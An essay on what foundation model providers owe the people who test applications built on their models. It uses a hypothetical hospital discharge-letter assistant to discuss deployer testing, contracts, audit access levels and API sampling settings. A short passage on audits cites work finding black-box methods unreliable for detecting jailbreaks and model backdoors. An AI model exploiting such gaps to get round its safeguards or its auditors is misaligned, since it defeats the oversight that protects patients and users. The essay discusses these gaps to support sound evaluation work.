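# What foundation model developers owe to the people who evaluate applications built on them

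## Models, applications and the people who test them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can be adapted to many tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and offer them to others, and are called providers. Many more organisations, called deployers, build or run products that use a provider's model. For example, a bank may run a chatbot, a law firm a search tool, and a hospital a program that drafts letters. The application is the whole product as people use it, which includes the model, its instructions (the prompt), the documents it draws on, any tools, the user interface and the human checks.

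Somebody has to find out whether the application works. The provider has usually tested the model at length but has never seen the hospital's notes. The hospital did not make the model and usually cannot look inside it. How much the provider should help is a question of AI governance, and the answer depends a good deal on how applications are built and what their testers lack.

### From a provider's model to a discharge letter

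A hypothetical hospital group sends home 2,000 patients a week, each with a discharge letter that tells the family doctor what happened and what should happen next. An AI assistant drafts the letter from the clinical notes, and a hospital doctor reads and signs it. Staff most fear that a letter will leave out a severe reaction to penicillin recorded in the notes, and that the next doctor will prescribe penicillin. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of computer-written discharge instructions, calls this kind of error an omission, the absence of information that the source contained and that safe care required. The opposite error is a hallucination, where the text adds something the source does not support. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a letter with a line missing still reads well.

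This hospital is invented, but real ones have built much the same thing. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the work at a London trust of five hospitals. The team first watched junior doctors write summaries to learn which documents they opened. Its software then gathered every note from a patient's stay, stripped out the formatting, and joined the notes into one text in the order they were created. After the first round of testing, the team dropped some kinds of note it judged less useful, including some nursing notes. When a patient's notes exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software cut the text into five overlapping pieces and had the model remove the repetition from each. Doctors and a data scientist wrote the prompt together and included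 four worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 then used the prompt and the prepared notes to write a summary.

GPT-4 ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose default content filter unexpectedly blocked some of the prompts because it classed their language as violent. The team had to set up its own filter before the assistant would run reliably.

Even a simple letter therefore involves several parties. OpenAI is the provider, Microsoft the cloud host and the hospital trust the deployer. The doctors who graded the drafts are application evaluators, a term that covers anyone who tests an application, whether they are on the deployer's staff, hired auditors or outside researchers. The patient had no say in any of this but suffers the consequences of a mistake.

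The chain can be longer. At the University Medical Centre in Groningen, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, tested a tool built into the hospital's record software, which is made by the American company Epic. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, again through Azure. Epic chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not replace it. Epic also wrote the prompt, whose exact text is proprietary. EU law calls a company like Epic a "downstream provider" and the hospital a "deployer", but here "deployer" covers both.

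### Two different things to evaluate

Model evaluation means testing the model alone, usually on general benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Application evaluation means testing the whole application on the work and the people it serves. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "model-level" and "product-level" evaluation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) had already argued that nobody can test a foundation model's safety in isolation. It also noted that builders often have access only to a "filtered" model, surrounded by extra components that change its output.

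The letter assistant shows how an application can fail even when its model does well on a benchmark. Suppose the model scores almost perfectly on a public test in which it must find the allergies in a sample note. In the hospital, a nurse records a patient's reaction in a nursing note, but the software doesn't pass nursing notes to the model. The letter omits the allergy, even though the model has performed exactly as its benchmark score would predict. The allergy could also be lost if the software deletes the line that mentions it while removing repetition, or if a tired doctor deletes that line from a correct draft. Conversely, an application with a mediocre model could be safe if the software copied the allergy list straight from the patient's record into every letter.

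*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents (programs that let a model carry out work over many steps) in their main business. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.41 out of 100 in one commercial product and 53.45 in another, a difference of about 11 points that came from the product around the model. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* explains more generally that a top-ranked model can still fail once a builder embeds it with specialist data, guardrails, document retrieval or multi-turn conversations.

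The evidence from the London hospitals is weaker than it seems. Between the first and second rounds, the team changed the notes and the prompt but not the model, and the share of summaries that doctors refused to sign fell from 47% to 18%. But the second round also let doctors answer "yes, with minor changes". The share of plain "yes" answers hardly moved, from 53% to 54%, so much of the improvement may come from the new answer option.

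Application evaluation is also slow and expensive, and the Groningen study, which is more careful than most, shows why. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the tool, without knowing which was which. Two clinicians rated each pair. The physicians' and the tool's summaries had the same median total score, 14 out of 15. The tool scored slightly lower on completeness, and twenty of its summaries scored very low. Both raters trusted the tool's summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. The raters reported no hallucinations.

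A hospital worried about allergies would still not have its answer, because Mehri and colleagues sorted the missing material into categories such as medication and medical history, with none for allergies. They also switched off editing by physicians to see the raw output, although in daily use physicians must review and edit each draft. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means they tested the application without one of its safety checks.

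Suppose one patient in ten has a recorded allergy. A sample of 292 letters would then include about 29 in which an allergy could be left out. When testers see no failures in *n* trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 29 trials, that is about 10%. Our hospital writes some 200 letters a week for patients with allergies, so a perfect test result would be compatible with 20 dangerous letters a week. To lower that upper limit to one a week, testers would need to check about 600 letters for patients with allergies and find no failures. Carenzo and colleagues put the clinician's time at about ten minutes per case, so this would take about 100 hours. Strictly, the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the choice of notes changed.

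GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026 standards, and newer ones very likely omit fewer details. But no model can mention an allergy if the application leaves it out of the model's input.

### How deployers test today

Few deployers do anything close to this. Van der Maden and colleagues give the fullest account of ordinary practice, based on interviews with 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked in healthcare, law, education and other fields, in organisations from tiny start-ups to very large firms, and mostly built on providers' models instead of training their own.

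Interviews with 19 people yielded ten practices. Four are ways of testing. Twelve people described "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system out and judges by feel. Seventeen gathered feedback from users, fifteen worked with experts in the field and thirteen tried automated tests. Three more practices concern the design of tests, such as turning a vague aim like "appropriate" into something a person can score. The last three are organizational: getting colleagues to agree on what they are measuring, writing methods down (only six people mentioned this) and arguing for time and money. None of the 19 ran the large public benchmark suites on their products, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

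Seventeen of the 19 also had results they did not know how to act on, a problem the study calls the results-actionability gap. Some results were too vague. One tester found a chatbot patronising, which was useful to know but did not show the team what to change. Other results were precise, but a poor score could come from the prompt, the retrieval of documents, the model, its settings or some combination. One participant, who worked on tools for law enforcement, asked, "Which dials do I change?" Our hospital would have the same problem the first time its clinicians marked 4% of test letters as incomplete.

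Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal, manual testing is a necessary adaptation to how language models behave, and that researchers should support it rather than try to replace it. Earlier researchers regarded it as a stage that teams would grow out of. The argument is plausible for judging tone or usefulness, but much less so for catching a letter that omits an allergy. If that error occurs in one letter in a thousand, someone who reads a dozen drafts by feel will almost never see it.

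One of those earlier studies, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), examined product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey with 332 responses. Its evidence comes from an earlier generation of models and one unusually well-equipped company, but the complaints are familiar. In the survey, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, 46.5% said that teams chose their measures ad hoc, and 40.4% reported trouble moving from one model to another. After such a move, one manager said, "you have to go through everything again". Van der Maden and colleagues cite the 76.6% figure as the share of teams' effort spent on manual tests, which is a different and stronger claim.

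More recent studies have similar findings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 teams with agents in real or pilot use and surveyed the builders of 86 more. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. In the survey, 74% relied on human judgement, though only 31 people answered that question. Some teams kept an old model running beside a new one because the upgrade had broken their workflow. Lu and colleagues questioned 27 companies from a start-up accelerator in the winter of 2025–26. Seventeen had low confidence that a new version of their product was better than the last, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Only three had a structured test set that ran automatically. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners, who described test sets that were often informal, specific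 to one application and never finished, because users kept finding new ways to break the application.

Official guidance has started to address application testing. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, on the grounds that most work on AI testing had examined the safety of models rather than the reliability of finished applications. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, turned the lessons into voluntary guidelines in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

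All these samples are small or self-selected. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people, fewer than 3% replied, and only 182 of the replies dealt with language models. The other researchers recruited largely through professional networks, events or, in one case, a single accelerator. The percentages in all these studies describe the people who answered and should not be taken to represent deployers in general. Nobody checked participants' accounts of what they do. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents, although Pan and colleagues did interview teams that build them.

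A larger gap, for deciding what providers should do, is that none of these studies gave some testers extra help from a provider and compared them with testers who had none. The studies show fairly convincingly that testers struggle, but not that providers could fix this.

### Which difficulties a provider could relieve

Many of the difficulties are the deployer's responsibility alone. A provider cannot decide what a good discharge letter contains in a particular hospital, choose which notes the software should read, find clinicians with a hundred hours to spare, or make managers act on a bad score. One of van der Maden's participants had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw their product if it scored badly, and got no answer. The deployer is also responsible for human checks. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a clinical review, says that any machine-written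 summary that could change an allergy entry needs a link to the source record and a clinician's explicit sign-off. The hospital or its software supplier has to build both.

Other difficulties originate with the model provider. The hospital cannot know that a model has changed unless someone tells it or it keeps testing. It also cannot see the provider's hidden instructions or filters, or the faults that other customers have reported. Because suppliers of proprietary models change versions on their own schedule, Carenzo and colleagues call for version control, audit trails and continued monitoring before anyone uses such a system in routine care.

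The results-actionability gap falls between the two. The hospital can do much of the investigation itself. If a letter omits an allergy, the hospital can check the text that went to the model. If the allergy is not there, the fault lies in the selection of notes. If it is there, the hospital can reword the prompt and run the same notes again to see whether the letter changes. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time like this. But the method only works if everything else stays the same, and the model is the one part the hospital cannot keep fixed by itself. A provider could therefore narrow the gap by helping to keep the model fixed, though this would not close it.

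Any of these upstream problems may originate with a company other than the foundation model's developer. In Groningen, Epic fixed the prompt and chose the model, and in London the troublesome filter came with the cloud service. Testers may lack something that the developer never withheld, or that it gave to an intermediary that did not pass it on.

Leaving aside for now why a provider might owe testers anything, there are six things it could supply:

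- Access is a way to run the model, and perhaps to adapt or inspect it, for the purpose of testing.
- A stable version is one that stays the same from the test to daily use, so that a result in March still describes the assistant in June.
- Documentation tells testers what the provider knows about the model's abilities, its weak points and whatever else shapes its answers.
- Test materials and tools are examples, grading rules and software that a deployer can reuse instead of starting from nothing.
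- Permission is the assurance that a tester who probes the model hard, and publishes what turns up, will not lose the account or face a lawsuit.
- Notice of faults means that when the provider learns its model tends to drop allergies from long records, the hospital hears about it before the next 2,000 letters go out.

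## Why a provider might owe testers anything

A provider could supply all six of these things, but whether it owes them to anyone depends first on what "owe" means. People use the word in at least four senses, and a provider can owe something in one sense but not in another.

### Four senses of "owe"

A legal duty comes from a statute or a court, and a regulator or an injured party can enforce it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires makers of general-purpose models to give certain information to companies that build on those models.

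A provider is bound by the promises it agrees to in a contract, but these give testers little. Under OpenAI's services agreement, the customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output is accurate and suits the customer's purpose. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI commits to protecting API customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, but this does not help a patient with an allergy who is harmed by an inaccurate output. In its *Business terms* (2023), since replaced, OpenAI warranted that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. It otherwise offered the service "as is" and did not promise that content would be accurate or that it would correct defects. Such a warranty also gives a provider some reason to keep its documentation vague, since every precise statement becomes a promise it could break.

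A moral duty is owed to someone and holds whether or not anyone has written it down. People who neglect it without an excuse deserve blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) treats accountability as a relation between parties and examines why computer systems make it hard to establish. In our hospital, the party with most at stake is the patient who reacts badly to penicillin. If the provider has a moral duty to help testers, it is mainly because the testers check the letters on that patient's behalf.

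Finally, some things are good practice, but nobody has a right to demand them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, advises providers in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). The guidance separates "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, from "recommended" ones that go further. For the most advanced models behind an API, the baseline includes clear documentation for the companies building on them, covering appropriate uses, limitations and ways to reduce risk. A hospital can point to this list in a negotiation, but a provider doesn't break any law or promise by ignoring it.

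Good practice can become an obligation over time. Partnership on AI wanted its guidance to inform the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and a large customer can write any of that guidance into a contract. A moral argument is therefore useful even where nobody can yet enforce its conclusion, because it gives legislators and negotiators a reason to ask for some things over others.

### An argument in four premises

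The main argument for a moral duty runs as follows:

1. The deployer answers for what its application does.
2. To do so it needs evidence from the application's own setting, which the provider cannot gather for every setting.
3. Some of that evidence depends on things only the provider controls.
4. The provider can supply those things at a cost that is small beside the harm avoided.

So the provider owes them to the deployer.

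The conclusion needs one more principle, roughly that anyone whose product contributes to a serious risk, and who can easily help prevent the harm, ought to do so. This is less demanding than a duty to rescue strangers, because the provider made the model and earns money each time the hospital uses it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach a similar principle from a legal perspective in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented.

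### Who answers for the letter

The hospital chose to use the assistant, decides which notes it reads, and employs the doctor who signs. Reed and colleagues conclude that the organisation using an AI system must stay primarily responsible, because it controls the environment the system acts in. Regulators have taken the same view. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and said that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible.

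Many people think providers owe more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, write that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, see a case for AI companies paying most of the cost of evaluations, because those companies gain most from advanced models. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, objected to how the draft EU AI Act assigned duties. A customer who used a general AI service for a purpose its maker had not intended would have taken on training and testing duties that it could never meet, while the company that trained the model would have had none. They expected some customers to pretend to comply.

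Much of this objection is right, but the argument still holds. Moving money or liability to the provider produces no evidence about whether this hospital's letters omit allergies. Someone still has to test there, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a company testing its own product has a conflict of interest. If OpenAI had to compensate every patient whose letter omitted an allergy, it would have more reason to help the hospital's testers. The objection does show, though, that a provider cannot make its model's faults the hospital's responsibility by handing over a document about them.

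Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring creates evidence against the organisation that monitors, so some organisations will prefer not to know. After receiving a warning about omitted allergies, a hospital can no longer say it didn't know, and its managers might prefer not to have received it. Patients would want the hospital to have the warning, which is a good reason to think of the provider's duty as ultimately a duty to patients.

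### Why the provider cannot do the testing itself

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that questions about safety mostly make no sense without a specified context. For example, a phishing email may read like an ordinary message about a deadline. The web page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model has no access to that page.

Their essay supports the hospital's case only in part, because it is mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, and they exclude over-reliance on flawed medical advice from its scope, saying it makes sense to study models for such harms. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems correct for discharge letters. A provider can test whether its model tends to omit allergies when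 it summarizes long records, and training the model to omit fewer would help every hospital that uses it.

Safety engineering provides a stronger argument. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits. Researchers working on the safety of advanced AI models typically study dangers that do not depend on a particular application. Both are necessary, but only tests in the hospital would catch the missing nursing notes.

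Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. Even a diligent provider cannot know its customers' many and changing uses of a model, and those customers cannot see how the provider built it. Often nobody knows enough about both to assess the risk.

If a provider had 10,000 customers and each needed 100 hours of checking, as our hospital does, the provider would need a million hours of specialist work to check every application itself. That work would take place in hospitals, banks and law firms whose records the provider has no right to read. Partnership on AI accordingly tells providers that companies building applications still need to evaluate their specific uses.

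### What the hospital cannot get by itself

Testers depend on the provider for information about only some risks. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the user of an AI system may not know about a risk: a supplier may know of it but keep it confidential, the supplier may not know either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. A provider can disclose a risk it has kept confidential, but not one it doesn't know about. If the model leaves out allergies only when the hospital's software has cut a record into overlapping pieces, the provider may have nothing to disclose.

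That leaves a few things only the provider can supply: a fixed version of the model, early notice of its withdrawal, the faults the provider already knows about, an account of what the provider adds to each request, and permission to test.

One reply is that a dissatisfied hospital can switch providers, though Cobbe and colleagues doubt that this is easy. AI services differ in the data they accept and the changes they permit, and suppliers who bundle several services make each one harder to replace. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability*, a law firm's advice to businesses, says that dependence on a single vendor is a particular concern for many deployers. Switching also means testing everything again, as the Microsoft manager complained. The evidence is limited, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented rather little about the actual relationships between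 these companies. Deployers also have more models to choose from now than in 2023, including some they can run themselves.

But even if switching were easy, it would help the hospital only if another provider offered what its current one doesn't. If one does, and customers can tell, competition may lead other providers to offer it too, and there is less need to talk about duties. If no provider offers it, the hospital's testers will still be limited in what they can find out after a switch.

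The hospital could also do more testing of its own, running the same 600 letters every week to see whether the results change. For finding omissions, this is better evidence than anything a provider could write. But the hospital would learn of a change only after it had happened, perhaps after several hundred letters had gone out. The testing would also take 100 hours of clinicians' time a week to detect changes that the provider could have announced by email.

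### What it would cost the provider

The claim about cost is the hardest to establish, because providers do not publish what this help costs them and no study has measured how much it helps. A rough calculation at least distinguishes cheap requests from expensive ones.

Suppose a provider's staff spend 200 hours investigating a fault and writing a clear notice about it. If the provider has 10,000 customers, that is 72 seconds per customer. An hour's conversation with each of them would take 10,000 hours. Now suppose a change to the model makes it leave out the allergy in one more of every hundred letters that should mention one. Our hospital writes about 200 such letters a week, so two more patients a week go home with a dangerous letter until someone notices. Over three months that is 26 patients in one hospital group. These figures are invented, but a notice does take far less staff time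 per customer than a conversation. The argument is therefore strong for information a provider can prepare once and send to everyone, and much weaker for individual help.

Besides taking staff time, helping testers carries risks. A detailed account of a model may reveal trade secrets, and some kinds of access help competitors copy the model or help criminals get round its safeguards. Partnership on AI allows for these risks. Its baseline practices include publishing test results and limitations, but it excepts findings whose release "carries sufficient risk of harm", and it asks for openness about safeguards only to the extent that this doesn't undermine them.

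These reasons justify refusing some requests but not all of them, because a tester seldom needs the secret itself. The hospital needs to know that the model loses details from very long records, but not which training method caused the weakness. When disclosure is risky, the provider should look for an answer that leaves out the risky part and still helps the tester. It has to weigh the risk of disclosure against the risk to the patient only if no such answer exists.

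Reed and colleagues point out that exchanging information by request works only if the people who need it can specify what they want and the people who have it can understand the need. A hospital is unlikely to ask about a weakness it has never heard of. This is a reason to issue general notices, which do not depend on anyone asking the right question.

### Does the contract settle it?

On a rival view, the provider owes only what it promised in the contract. The best case for it is that a hospital group has lawyers and a budget, and nobody forces it to draft letters with AI. If it wants a version of the model that stays fixed for three years, it can offer to pay for one. If providers had to supply this to everyone, prices would rise, and a company that uses a model to sort holiday photographs would help pay for the hospital's safety. Under negotiated contracts, each customer can buy the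 help it needs, and both sides know what they owe, which they would not under a vague moral duty. The hospital also agreed to do the evaluating when it signed.

This view is right about anything beyond a basic minimum, such as a dedicated engineer or an unusually long guarantee. But it has three weaknesses as a complete account of what a provider owes.

Two parties can agree how to divide a loss between themselves, but their agreement cannot remove a duty that either of them owes to someone who did not sign it, such as the patient.

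Customers also rarely negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues write that providers typically offer standard-form contracts, at least to smaller clients, on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis. They attribute this to the provider depending little on each customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for something essential to its business. A customer also can't put a price on information it doesn't know exists.

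Lastly, the clause that makes the hospital solely responsible for evaluating the output weakens the case of a provider who relies on it. By including the clause, the provider in effect admits that someone has to test and assigns that job to the customer. A company that assigns a job to another party and then, for no good reason, withholds what only the company can supply for the job treats that party unfairly, even if that party signed the contract.

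The contract view also leaves out testers who have no contract covering their testing, such as an academic studying discharge letters across several hospitals. Their claim is somewhat weaker than the hospital's, because they are not responsible for the letters. But their work concerns the same patients, and they may report problems that the hospital would prefer to overlook.

### The comparison with suppliers of parts

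When a car maker buys brakes from another company, the supplier provides specifications and test results, gives warning before it changes the design, and reports defects. The car maker still has to test the whole car. Reed and colleagues note that other legal scholars have compared AI supply chains to manufacturing chains like this one, and the comparison supports much of the argument so far.

A contributor to an online discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* compares using a metal rod that meets a safety standard with using the same rod in the same car when no standard exists. The car is equally safe in both cases, but using the rod is sensible only in the first. Similarly, documentation changes what the hospital has good reason to believe about the model without changing the model itself.

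The comparison with brakes fails in several ways, and two of them mean it cannot justify demanding a guarantee of performance in the hospital. First, engineers can state how well a brake does its one job within set limits, but a foundation model has no fixed job, so no provider can honestly certify that it will omit fewer than one allergy in 10,000. Second, Cobbe and colleagues caution that statistical guarantees for single components may fail once someone combines them.

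A model provider differs from a car-parts supplier in other ways that strengthen its duty. A brake maker cannot alter a brake overnight once it is in a car. But a model behind an API stays on computers that the provider or a cloud host controls, and Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers use their contracts to reserve the right to change or withdraw it at will. A supplier that keeps control of a part after the sale bears more responsibility for it. Large car makers can also insist on inspecting a supplier's factory. A hospital buying from OpenAI lacks that purchasing power, so it has to rely on the provider's duties.

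### Hard cases

Some providers publish a model's weights for anyone to download for free. They may receive no payment and have no list of users, and they have no practical way to recall the model. Partnership on AI therefore spreads responsibility over the provider, those who adapt the model, those who host it and those who build applications, and concedes that providers have limited means of making anyone follow their guidance. Giving the model away weakens the provider's duty, mostly because the provider earns and controls less, but doesn't remove it. A hospital that holds the weights can keep its own copy unchanged, so it needs no promise of stability, but it still cannot know what the provider's tests found. Publishing those findings beside the weights, and posting a public notice when a serious fault is discovered, takes little work. A university group with no staff to maintain its model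 after release would owe less than a large company.

When a cloud host sits between the developer and the tester, each company is responsible to testers for what it controls, so Microsoft, not OpenAI, was responsible for explaining the filter in London. Cobbe and colleagues find that participants in these chains often cannot see more than a step or two away, which makes it hard to pass information along. Publishing notices openly solves most of this problem, and when a notice has to stay confidential, the host should have a duty to pass it on.

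The British financial regulator requires the firms it supervises to secure certain terms from companies that run important services for them, including disclosure of developments that could materially affect the service and access for the firm's auditors. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A clinic with three doctors usually has no comparable support. OpenAI's 2023 terms also limited either side's liability, in most cases, to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, so a clinic that had spent $2,000 in that time could generally have recovered no more than that.

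The clinic needs more help than the bank and is likely to get less. Since the duty rests on harm to patients, warnings, documentation and notice of changes should not depend on how much the customer pays, though individual support reasonably can. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish lists of what users should obtain from their suppliers. Suppliers would not have to comply, but they would find it harder to refuse, and the lists would help the clinic more than the bank. What any provider can do is also limited. If the clinic has nobody to check 600 letters, it should probably not be sending letters drafted by an AI.

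Suppose a provider's usage policy forbids sending medical letters that no clinician has read, and a clinic sends them anyway. The provider may close the account, and it has no duty to help the clinic test a service the clinic should not be running. But the patients have broken no policy, so if the provider knows that the model omits allergies, it should still make sure a warning reaches the clinic. An auditor investigating the clinic should also not lose access because of what the clinic did.

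### Three questions to ask of any request

Testers can ask a provider for a great many things, and the argument does not support all of them. It supports a request when the answers to three questions come out the right way:

1. **Is the item needed?** Without it, a competent tester would be unable to answer a question that bears on real harm from the application.
2. **Does only the provider have it?** The tester cannot produce it or get it elsewhere at reasonable cost.
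3. **Can a narrower form serve?** If a summary, a warning or supervised access would answer the same question with less risk or expense, the provider owes that and no more.

The hospital needs a set of 600 records with every allergy marked, but the provider does not owe it one, because the hospital is better placed to make it. Publishing a sample set would still be good practice for the provider. The provider does not owe the hospital a copy of the model's entire training data either, because the hospital does not need data that would not show whether the nursing notes reach the model.

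The London filter is a different case. When a prompt fails, the testers need to know whether the filter or the model stopped it, and only the company running the filter can be sure. Publishing the filter's full rules might help people evade them, but an error message that identifies the filter as the cause would be enough, and the company owes the hospital at least that.

Sometimes even the narrowest useful form of what a tester requests will be expensive or dangerous to supply. The provider can then no longer be said to give up little, and its duty depends on how serious the harm is and how much the requested item would do to prevent it. A missing allergy can kill a patient, so a hospital can reasonably ask a provider to accept more expense or risk than a company sorting holiday photographs can.

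## What can be tested through an API

Most deployers reach a foundation model through an API, or application programming interface. The hospital's software sends a prompt and a patient's notes to the provider's or a cloud host's computers, which return a draft letter. The hospital needs this access to run the assistant, so its testers already have it. How much they can learn depends on which settings they may change and what the API returns besides the letter.

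### Kinds of access

Auditors usually describe access by how far they can see into a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four kinds:

- **Black-box** access lets a tester send inputs and study the outputs.
- **Grey-box** access adds a partial view of the model at work, such as its written reasoning, the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some of its internal activity.
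- **White-box** access opens up everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **Outside-the-box** access covers what surrounds the model: documentation, training data, source code, logs, versions without safety training, and the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, because a tester can read a provider's documents without seeing anything inside the model.

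*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the first three terms but defines them differently. It counts fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues class it as outside-the-box. It also counts access to a model's raw reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues call it grey-box. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-wrote both papers, which came out in the same month, so the terminology is evidently not settled. A hospital that asks a provider for "grey-box access" may not get what it expects, and would do better to name the items it wants.

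Both papers are about auditing the most capable ("frontier") models, often before release. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, even the lowest level, black-box access, includes querying a model before it goes on sale, so a hospital that tests a model already on the market would fall below it. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the lightest of their four levels of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which few hospitals would spend on checking letters.

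Both papers also build on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Casper and others published in 2024. Charnock and colleagues report that it found black-box methods unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). Its point about backdoors still holds, but the paper is now dated. It came out before providers sold models that work through a problem in hidden text before answering, and before they withdrew several controls that testers then had.

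Some of the auditors' reasons for wanting more access do not apply to the hospital. An auditor who asks whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to find the worst it can do, and overlooking a single method can make the answer wrong. Such auditors therefore want versions without safety training and the ability to switch off the filters. The hospital wants to know how often the assistant fails on ordinary notes with its safety training and every filter in place, because that is the version that will write letters to patients.

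Charnock and colleagues' other reasons for wanting access apply well to testing applications. They want log-probabilities because these make estimates more precise, and reasoning text because it helps a tester tell a refusal from a lack of ability. They also want to see how filters respond, and to be allowed enough requests per hour to get meaningful results. A hospital trying to find out why a letter left out penicillin could use all of these.

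### Sampling settings

An API's controls can change quickly. As an example, the table compares older models in Anthropic's Claude family with Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026.

| What the tester wants to do | Older Claude models | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change how randomly the model picks words | Opus 4.6 allows it while reasoning is off | Returns an error |
| Read the model's reasoning | Sonnet 3.7 returned it in full; Opus 4.6 returns a summary | Returns a summary, but only on request |
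| Switch the reasoning off | Opus 4.8 has it off by default | Returns an error |
| Write the first words of the answer | Opus 4.5 allows it while reasoning is off | Returns an error |
| Learn why a filter stopped a request | No category before Opus 4.7 | Names a policy category |

The first row concerns sampling. A model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Three settings have traditionally adjusted the pick. *Temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to one. *Top-k* keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

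Suppose that after the heading "Allergies:" the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 70% and "none" 30%. At a temperature of 1, about 30% of letters will list "none". At 0.5 the share falls to about 16%, since 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.155. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always writes "penicillin".

Testers liked a temperature of zero because it made results easier to repeat, so if the hospital reworded its prompt and the letter changed, the new wording was probably the cause. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic rejects any value of the three settings other than the default and recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects requests to every model if they include any of the three, even at its default value. Older models still accept them through earlier versions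 of the API.

This loss is smaller than it appears. Anthropic points out in its advice on moving to newer models that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. In the example above, a temperature of zero would also have hidden the problem, because a tester who saw "penicillin" every time would not know that the model came close to writing "none". The hospital cannot change the setting in daily use either, so a test at the default measures what patients will get.

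Finding the cause of an error does take more work. Suppose one patient's letter omits the allergy in 30% of runs and a new prompt cuts that to 10%. The hospital would need about 60 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The runs are cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. A run with a long record of 100,000 tokens as input and 5,000 tokens of reasoning and letter as output would cost 50 cents, and all 120 runs would cost $60. Software can search each letter for the word "penicillin", so no clinician has to read all 120.

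Testers can still adjust Claude's "effort" setting, which has five levels on recent Opus models and controls how much work the model puts into a response. A hospital should test at the level it will use. It should also repeat the comparison when it changes models, because Anthropic changed the amount of work behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 but kept the names.

Testers can also no longer write the beginning of the model's answer. With older models, a tester could start the letter with "Allergies:" and see how the model continued. Newer models reject this, but the hospital can require a fixed output format with a field for allergies. That is probably a better design for a discharge letter, since an empty field is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

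### Log-probabilities

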